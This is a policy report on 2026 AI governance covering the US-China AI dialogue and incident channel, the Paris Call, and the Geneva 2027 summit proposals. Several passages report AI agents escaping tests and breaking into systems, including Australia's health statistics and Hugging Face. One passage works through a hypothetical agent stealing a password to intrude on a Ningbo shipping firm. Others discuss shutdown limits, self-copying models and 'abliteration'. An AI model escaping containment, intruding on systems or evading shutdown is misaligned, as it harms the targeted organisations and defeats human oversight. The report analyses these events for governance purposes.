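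The same experts doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when a model that anyone can download causes serious harm. Each grouping includes only one of the two countries, so neither grouping is a natural place for that cooperation to begin.

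## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also extended their trade truce by two months. The same officials negotiated both subjects, so the AI talks could suffer if the truce fails.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

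Fudan University traces government talks on AI to the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in California in November 2023. Officials met only once as a result, in Geneva in May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but neither offered a way to check it. Biden left office two months later. The next official talks on AI took place in September 2026, 28 months after the talks in Geneva.

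### From a trade war to a dialogue

In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods to more than 100 percent. They lowered them in May. After Xi and President Trump met in South Korea that October, the two countries agreed to a one-year truce in which each suspended tariffs and export controls it had announced. The truce is due to expire on 10 November 2026.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China also had economic reasons to keep talking. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Beijing as trying to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

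Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators believed the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was winning the AI race, particularly after 28 other countries joined China in an AI partnership in Shanghai in July. But the presidents had agreed to the talks two months before the Shanghai signing. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, may better explain why an alert system became part of the plan.

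The two sides worked out the details at a trade meeting in New York on 20 September, where the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the teams also discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations. The Americans proposed an alert system at the meeting for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

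Trump and Xi sounded far apart on AI when they met in Washington four days later. That morning Trump said he wanted to leave AI as it was and that China agreed with him. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi then urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). An incident channel suited both presidents because it does not restrict what companies may build, so Trump could keep opposing regulation and Xi could present it as a step towards control.

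### Two official texts

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence, or SI | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
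| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Chinese officials did not use it in their account, so Beijing either had not agreed or did not feel bound to use it. Taken literally, the American wording might exclude an ordinary AI agent that hacked a hospital. The White House probably did not intend that, but neither government defined "incident".

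Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so they presumably counted the New York talks as the first.

The two governments disagreed more openly about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported talks with China but wrote that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should also discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).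 The two governments can exchange warnings without settling this disagreement, but it would matter if they began writing common tests for AI models.

The trade terms were more specific than the AI terms. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the two-month extension of the truce and further work on tariff cuts. Each country would cut tariffs on roughly $30 billion of the other's exports, mostly non-sensitive products such as food and holiday decorations. A new Board of Trade, which the presidents had agreed on in May, would choose the products. China also agreed to buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. An official could check the coal promise against customs records, but could check the AI promises only by whether the agreed steps happened on schedule.

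The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This may matter for AI too, because soldiers could be the first to notice an incident.

### Bessent's agenda

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences.

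China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither testing nor human authority over decisions, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Bessent may have been describing an American proposal.

An exchange on testing could still be valuable, because China does not belong to the International Network of safety institutes. Even the Network's own members got different scores from the same model until they compared methods. American and Chinese testers could do the same without revealing much. They would find it harder to discuss tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since a good test reveals what the testers know about weapons. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder progress.

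### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent, who travelled with Trump, had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. EconoTimes reported two days before the meeting that the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

There is no public record of such an exchange between officials in November, and neither government has published a list of participants or an agreed result. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as the exchange, which September's loose wording would allow. In that case, the exchange was one subject in a meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, and probably no one compared testing methods.

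Each side described the conversation differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication and coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. That account has no reference to guardrails, a dialogue round or an incident channel.

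On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He then added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much narrower commitment. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first commitment but probably not the second.

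Either version would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima commitment in 2024, whereas China's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention military AI. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In February, both governments had also declined to endorse the voluntary A Coruña principles on human responsibility for AI weapons.

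### What an alert would need

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening, and a mistake in the test environment leaves it connected to the internet. The agent steals a password and breaks into the computers of a shipping company in Ningbo, a large Chinese port. The shipping company's records show which ships are carrying military supplies. Its engineers see a skilled intruder working from American servers. The American developer does not notice the escape until Sunday.

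For an alert to help, the two governments would have to settle at least five things in advance.

| Question | What they would have to settle | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Which incidents require an alert | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Contact | Which office sends the alert and which receives it at any hour | Nothing on who would staff the channel |
| Content | What facts the alert must contain | Nothing |
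| Confidentiality | Who may see the alert and how they may use it | Nothing |
| Response | What each side does next | Nothing |

The threshold for using the channel is hard to set because few incidents look serious at first. The OpenAI model that got into Australia's health statistics system in June 2026 reached non-public parts of it, but the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. One official might call the incident minor on that basis, while another might call any entry into a foreign government's system serious. If the threshold is too low, the channel will fill with reports of minor accidents, but if it is too high, officials will spend the crucial hours discussing whether to use it.

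The US government also cannot warn China about an incident until the developer reports it. Australia, an American ally, learned of the June break-in only months later. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the reports go to a state office, and the legal definition might not cover the Ningbo case. For a channel between governments to work quickly, companies would have to report incidents to their own governments just as quickly.

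Speed affects whether the receiving government believes an alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 intrusions like the one in Ningbo, 900 are deliberate American spying and 100 are accidents. Washington reports 80 of the accidents before China discovers them. It falsely reports only 9 of the spying operations as accidents, because warning China would end the spies' access. Of these 89 early alerts, 80 are true, or about 90 percent. Once China has discovered an intrusion, though, Washington has little to lose by calling a spying operation an accident. If it does so in half of the 900 cases, there are 450 false alerts alongside the 80 true ones, and only about 15 percent are true. The example shows how an alert sent before China discovers the intrusion could calm officials in Beijing, while the same alert sent afterwards would sound like an excuse.

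The engineers in Ningbo would want to know which password the agent stole, what flaw it used and whether it left copies of itself behind. But the same details could help Chinese hackers attack American companies whose systems have the same flaw, and might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Washington would therefore want China to promise to use the information only for defence, but could not easily check whether China had kept that promise.

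Beijing might then ask the developer to shut down the agent, demand the test records or disconnect the American servers. Without an agreed procedure, a Chinese attempt to stop the agent could look like a cyberattack on an American company. Christopher LaRoche worries about such misreadings in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument, the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so each could mistake a technical event for an attack.

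The governments may have settled some of this in private, and they would have good reasons to keep a contact's name or a technical procedure secret. But the threshold should be public, because companies have to know which incidents to report. Officials could also send a harmless test message each month and work through an invented case once a year, which would help them find problems such as a missing phone number before a real incident.

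### The truce and the two presidents

The dialogue depends heavily on the trade relationship. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI alongside tariffs, and Trump and Xi approved both at the same summit. The extended trade truce expires in January 2027. BigGo Finance reports that the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but according to AsiaOne they appear to have left that decision to another meeting in Miami in mid-December. In the week before Bessent's speech, Greer pressed He Lifeng to keep China's promises on farm purchases and rare earths, while China complained about American trade restrictions (Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026)).

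It also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Bessent said that relations between the countries are now defined by the relationship between their presidents, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Geneva talks of 2024 did not continue after the previous change of president. Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, is more hopeful, and told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms agreed in September looked like an attempt to make the stability more durable. That would require officials who meet even when their presidents do not, and there is no public evidence yet that the AI dialogue has such officials.

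So far, quarrels have not stopped the presidents from discussing AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. On 20 November Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" in an interview in which he also praised the military agreement. Five days later Washington proposed new duties of 20 percent on Chinese goods. Neither government has publicly withdrawn from the AI dialogue, but this is weak evidence that the dialogue is resilient, because there was no scheduled round for either to cancel.

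Linking AI to trade can help to enforce a promise that is hard to keep, as in the game described earlier, but an alert channel is easy to maintain. Each government has its own reasons to prevent an accident from becoming a conflict, so the link probably adds little support, and it lets either side suspend the channel when it is angry about tariffs. China used silence in this way after the balloon incident of 2023. The two governments could reduce the danger by moving the channel out of the trade talks and agreeing to keep it open during any dispute. An exchange on testing would reveal more information and might depend more on good relations.

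Even a fragile channel between these two countries could matter more than a declaration that 90 states endorse. The United States and China lead in AI, and their armed forces are the most likely to misread each other. A timely message from Washington could get the engineers in Ningbo to change a password and persuade their government not to retaliate, which the New Delhi Declaration would not do. Sending such a message would also be a real change of conduct, because a government would be admitting a failure to its main rival. There is no public record of either government having done so.

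### States outside the channel

The incident channel has only two members, so nothing in the September agreement requires either government to warn anyone else. If the escaped agent had entered a port in Brazil instead of Ningbo, Washington could have kept quiet without violating the agreement. Australia is not part of the channel, even though an American model actually entered its health system.

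Other governments may also worry that the two powers will set standards for everyone. At the UN Dialogue in July, Yoshua Bengio complained that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely deciding the speed and direction of AI, and called for an international and democratic approach (ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*). Guo's answer about the UN may have reassured some of these governments, but under Wang Yi's proposal for globally applicable rules, Washington and Beijing would still discuss the rules first. According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. If the G20 agrees, countries such as Brazil and India would lose one forum where they could take part.

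In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons objected that they would be giving up more than the two powers, and won a clause in which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Most countries eventually joined, but many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. US-China talks on AI could likewise produce rules that other states accept, but those states would have more influence if they took part before Washington and Beijing had agreed on a draft.

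## The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, ten days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a small group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither the United States nor China signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did. Several governments outside the US-China channel obtained promises directly from companies that build frontier models.

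### From Hiroshima to Évian

Much of what developers promised in Paris was already in a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 published in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The code, for developers of advanced AI, came out of the Hiroshima process, which G7 leaders had launched at their summit in Hiroshima that May. Under the code, companies should test their models throughout development and use, publish what the models can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Since 2025, they have been able to report their practices to the OECD in a common format.

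By 2026 leaders were giving the process less attention. Tanner and colleagues report that officials updated the reporting format in May, but that G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts they adopted at their summit in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June.

The French hosts took the new step of inviting executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and other companies to Évian. Leaders discussed regulation and AI infrastructure with them over a working lunch. The G7 also talked about sharing information on incidents, but its most definite AI commitments concerned children, such as making chatbots adapt their language to a child's age. In a July article cited by Tanner and colleagues, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, argued that the G7 should accept an offer of AI standards but make it enforceable.

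That month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about Washington's role. The United States is one of the governments missing from the Paris Call.

### The Call for Control

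Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued in mid-September that governments should act on AI, since they would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). A week earlier, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

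On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued an appeal with 20 other leaders. President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) counts 20 countries among them, including Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

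- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

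Norwegian experts called the appeal toothless. One of them, Professor Morten Goodwin, said it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). He was right that the appeal forces nobody to do anything. The criticism is strongest for the first request, because a government that wants mandatory testing could pass a law instead of asking companies for it. The third request does need other states, and the signatories were at least specific about what the institution should do.

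Support grew to about 30 countries by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). France had not signed at the launch, and the headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned its absence. Seven weeks after the launch, France hosted a meeting on the same subject and produced its own text.

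### Who signed in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron held the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined, though his government did not sign.

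Official pages give two different lists of signatories.

| Published by | States | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 9 November | Six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Ten: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | Four: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| Netherlands, 10 November | Nine: the same six, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | Nine: the same companies without Sakana AI | None listed |

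The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) notes that the Call remains open and that the list is changing, so Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain probably joined within a day. The list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the latest official one, although Stanciuc was still reporting six states and ten companies that evening. It is unclear whether Sakana AI, a Japanese company, withdrew or was left out by mistake.

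The wording also differs slightly. The word "verification" is missing from a list of urgent subjects in the Canadian version but appears in the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list is part of a summary of the day's discussions, so the difference does not change any commitment.

Four of the G7 countries signed, but Germany, Italy and the United States did not. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September appeal are on the Dutch list. Singapore, which has helped lead all the joint tests by the International Network of safety institutes, is missing, as are South Korea, India and the EU.

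Google and Meta are the most important companies missing from the signatories. Amazon, xAI and every Chinese developer are also missing, although three Chinese companies had accepted the Seoul commitments. Several signatories do not compete at the frontier, such as Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, and Black Forest Labs, which is best known for models that generate images.

### What governments and companies promised

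The Call centres on common evaluation, accountability, and incident reporting with early warnings. Some promises apply to all signatories and others only to governments or developers, and some are worded much more strongly than others.

| Promise | Made by | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Everyone | "Committed", with no date or responsible body |
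| Publish evaluation findings in a standard format | Everyone | "Agree", for "non-sensitive" findings |
| Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Everyone | "Commit", but only as demanding as those standards |
| Share timely information on serious incidents | Everyone | "Recognize the value" |
| Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | "Commit", with no date |
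| Clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit", with no qualification |
| Support independent evaluation | Developers | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Be able to shut models down | Developers | "Commit", for operations "within their control" |

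The signatories want common evaluation methods to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. Governments had left these dangers out of the New Delhi Declaration nine months earlier. The signatories also want a public repository that could hold testing tools and stress-test results. They expect existing bodies such as the International Network to help make results comparable, but they offered the Network no money. Only four of the Network's ten members signed the Call.

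The strongest language is on safety standards, where every signatory promises "strict compliance" under the oversight of national authorities. The effect depends on what those authorities require. In Europe, a developer must follow the AI Act whether it signs or not. In the United States, as Tanner and colleagues explain, Trump's order of 2 June lets developers choose whether to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Because that scheme is voluntary, promising to comply with it does not commit a developer to much.

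The signatories jointly endorse "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but the developers' own paragraph limits their support to cases where it is appropriate, proportionate and consistent with existing practices. Companies can therefore keep their current practices, since one that does not let outsiders test its models can argue that testing would be inappropriate. The leaders behind the September appeal had asked for mandatory testing.

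In the section on incidents, the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but promise only to explore whether a new mechanism would help and what it might cover. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a government's health statistics in Australia. If the same happened to a signatory such as Norway, OpenAI could wait months to tell the government without clearly breaking the Call. The Call also drops the proposed international institution.

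The governments' firmest promise is the whistleblower channel, which each can set up without anyone else's agreement. It might bring them information that a company would rather keep private. But an employee in San Francisco who reported a danger to the Norwegian government would still depend on American law for protection against dismissal or lawsuits.

### The shutdown promise

Developers promised mechanisms for stopping their models, including during training and while only their own staff are using them. This is one of the more useful parts of the Call. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a test, so a mechanism that worked only on released products would not have stopped them in time.

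How well a shutdown works depends on where the model is running. When an agent acts inside somebody else's network, the model behind it often runs in a data centre that the developer owns or rents. The agent sends what it finds to the data centre, and the model chooses the next step. If the developer cuts the connection, the agent stops, but any passwords it has stolen remain compromised and any ordinary program it has installed can keep running.

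A developer has no such control over copies that other people hold. Mistral and Black Forest Labs release models that anyone can download, and neither company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A developer also could not switch off a stolen copy, or one that a model had made of itself on an outside server. The phrase "within their control" excludes all these cases.

The developers also acknowledge that people can remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. They agree that addressing this risk is important but do not promise a remedy.

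The developers also promise only that they will be able to stop a model, and do not say when they would do so. In Seoul, companies had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remained intolerable, a promise that OpenAI and Anthropic have since weakened. The Paris Call contains no comparable condition. It also does not specify how fast a shutdown must work or who would test it. A company could build a working shutdown switch and never use it, though the switch would still be useful if an agent escaped.

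### The case for middle powers

The Paris Call is close to what Mark Carney recommended in his Davos speech, a coalition of middle powers formed around a single issue. The case for it begins with the companies, which know what their models can do and can change how they test or release them without waiting for a treaty. In September, Altman and Amodei had asked the Security Council for more international oversight than Washington would accept, and other governments could at least treat that request as sincere.

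These governments also have more to bargain with than their small share of frontier AI suggests. Britain, France, Japan and Canada have institutes that can test models, and companies want to sell to all nine countries. Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals are essential for making advanced chips. The signatories have not threatened to withhold any of this, and doing so would be costly.

The ban on anti-personnel landmines is a precedent. Canada started the negotiations in 1996, outside the UN's disarmament talks, and Norway hosted the final round. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa without the United States, Russia or China. The United States never joined, but under Presidents Obama and Biden its policy was to limit its own use of the mines to the Korean Peninsula. A rule made by middle powers thus had some influence on a great power that rejected it.

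The comparison with the landmine treaty has limits. Each government that joined the treaty gave up its own mines, so it reduced the danger even while large armies stayed out. The nine states in Paris have few frontier models to restrain, and most of the Call's practical value comes from the American companies. The landmine treaty has also suffered from the decline in security. Finland, which signed the Paris Call, left the treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

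### Objections

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits. Suppose two companies find that their models give a novice equally serious help with a biological weapon. One cancels its release, while the other publishes a summary in the standard format and releases its model. Neither has clearly broken the Call, because the signatories did not agree on how much help is too much.

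On the day of the meeting, Macron described the result more generously, writing that the participants had obtained "engagements de tous" (commitments from everyone) and that safety would rest on each party's commitment. But "everyone" cannot have included Bessent's government. A better defence is that common limits require common measurements, which even the safety institutes lacked in their first joint test, so governments should agree on methods first. They could still have set a date for finishing those methods, but the Call has no deadline for that either.

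In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Nichols (2026) questions how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China, and finds it unclear how anyone would enforce them. Competition makes these problems worse, because Google and Meta can take customers from a signatory that delays a model for outside testing.

The American companies also answer to a government that has not accepted the Call. The US government had already held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer. Tanner and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The June order on frontier models created a classified process for deciding which models it covers. If officials classified a finding about a dangerous capability, the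 developer could not lawfully share it with France or Norway, whatever it had signed in Paris.

This is a risk, but no failure has been demonstrated so far. The American government does not appear to have told any company to stay away, and Bessent's presence suggests some interest in the subject. The day after the Paris meeting, he spoke in favour of exchanging testing practices and incident alerts with China. The Call is most likely to work on matters that the American government supports or does not care about. These may include common testing formats but probably not binding limits on American models.

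*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December. Two of the three had signed the Paris Call weeks earlier, so they evidently did not think it was enough. Google DeepMind's request also shows that Google was not rejecting all restrictions when it stayed away from Paris. Companies may prefer rules that apply to every competitor, which nine middle powers cannot impose.

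### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India and most other large economies, so it could bring in the governments that the Paris Call lacks. Britain will chair the G20 that year and can put AI on the agenda.

Britain cannot decide the outcome, because the G20 works by consensus and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Britain could face the same difficulty as the hosts of the AI summits, who won American and Chinese support by keeping their texts general. Agreement may be most likely on testing standards. Britain coordinates the International Network, whose July guidance builds on an American guideline, so Washington would at least be considering methods its own officials helped write.

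## Geneva 2027 and the proposals for a permanent structure

The fifth AI summit will open in Geneva on 21 June 2027, sixteen months after the New Delhi summit. The series still has no members, staff or budget of its own, so it will continue only as long as governments keep volunteering to host it. In 2025 a group of researchers proposed a more permanent structure, but governments have adopted little of it.

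### What Switzerland plans

The summit will last two days at Palexpo, the conference centre where the first UN Dialogue met. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a web page from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as using AI to bring prosperity to everyone and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. Safety is therefore an official aim again, after the New Delhi Declaration left it out. But "safe use" is a broad phrase that could refer to a hospital's scheduling software or to a frontier model that escapes from a test.

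The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti in August 2026 to coordinate the preparations. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine but kept its agreement with an international research institute near Moscow, so she has seen a scientific body try to keep working during a political rupture. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), she is to bring in senior participants and suggest initiatives that could outlast the summit.

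In internal papers from 2025, two Swiss government departments explained why they wanted to host the summit (UVEK and EDA, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, 2026). The government later released the papers under its freedom of information law. The departments hoped to mediate between rival powers, show off Swiss research and protect Geneva. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of its digital policy to New York, and that American policy was shrinking the international organisations in Geneva.

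This means the summit partly competes with the UN process it is supposed to complement. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who led the negotiation of Europe's AI treaty, promised not to duplicate existing forums and added in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that no single institution could govern AI. The United Nations will hold the second session of its Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the summit, so the Swiss could at least take up points that governments have just discussed there.

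The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. According to the departments, Britain spent about 43 million francs on the Bletchley summit, and France spent 13 million euros on the Paris summit, excluding security. Switzerland planned to save money by inviting ministers rather than heads of government, who need far more protection. The draft budget of December 2025 set aside 305,000 francs for branding and 85,000 for the working groups that would prepare the summit's content, but had no line for work after the summit.

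The core summit is by invitation only, and the organisers budgeted lunch for about 2,200 people. Sponsors paying at least 250,000 francs were to receive a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for senior guests. The government has since said that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. Although a place on a panel does not give a company control of the agenda, it does give the company a chance to speak that a small campaign group could not afford.

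Switzerland won the right to host the summit by lobbying India. There is no written procedure for choosing a host, but the departments describe a custom by which the current host helps choose the next one. So they planned a stand and an event in New Delhi, helped to chair a working group there, and looked for allies against rival candidates. India had not yet confirmed the choice in December 2025. The Swiss president announced it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 and also named the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028, according to Swissinfo.

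Swiss experts and politicians want more than another declaration. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), a consultation drawing on a roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions, found demand for a few practical tools and a way to follow them up. It advised against attempting a universal treaty. Many contributors also wanted to discuss military AI, which the Paris statement excluded and the great powers declined to address at A Coruña.

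Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, goes further in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026), calling for an international basis for handling extreme risks, together with independent testing. He reports that members from every parliamentary group have backed a motion for a more ambitious summit with funding to match, and that the government supports it.

### The Oxford proposals

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the improvised run of summits needed a more formal structure. The memo, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, had 30 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese scholars and Duncan Snidal, who had helped to catalogue the world's informal organisations.

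They wanted to keep the series focused on advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day, without shutting out most of the world. They therefore proposed two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be states with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation, and leading companies would attend, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a much wider group of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public.

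The memo suggests 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. All 16 endorsed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. The list includes every member of the International Network of safety institutes except Kenya, as well as China, which is not a member. Technical meetings under Track 1 could therefore let Chinese officials compare testing methods with the Network's members, which they cannot do now.

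| Recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Annual summits, with technical and ministerial meetings in between | Partly adopted: summits continue at intervals of 12 to 16 months, without regular meetings in between |
| A small permanent team that works with each host's own staff | Not adopted |
| Two tracks of participation | Not adopted |
| Track 1 members choose hosts from competing bids, two years ahead, with regions taking turns | Partly adopted: a 2028 host was known two years ahead, but Track 1 does not exist |
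| A Track 1 committee sets a multi-year agenda, and past, present and future hosts work together | Mostly not adopted: hosts consult informally but choose their own themes |
| Regular contact with the UN and the International Network | Informal contact only |

Eighteen months later, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to their proposals in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They welcomed the wider participation and the naming of hosts up to 2028, but found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas set by hosts and an ad hoc secretariat. They again called for two tracks, a lasting secretariat, shared agenda-setting and technical meetings.

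Most of the original ideas have precedents. In the G20, the previous, current and next hosts form a "troika" to hand over work. Countries bid to host the UN climate conferences, and three successive presidencies of the Council of the EU share an 18-month programme. The G7 manages with a small team that changes with each presidency. The Global Partnership on AI, an older forum that France and Canada launched, has a secretariat at the OECD. The memo warns that using the OECD for the summits could damage trust, because China is not a member.

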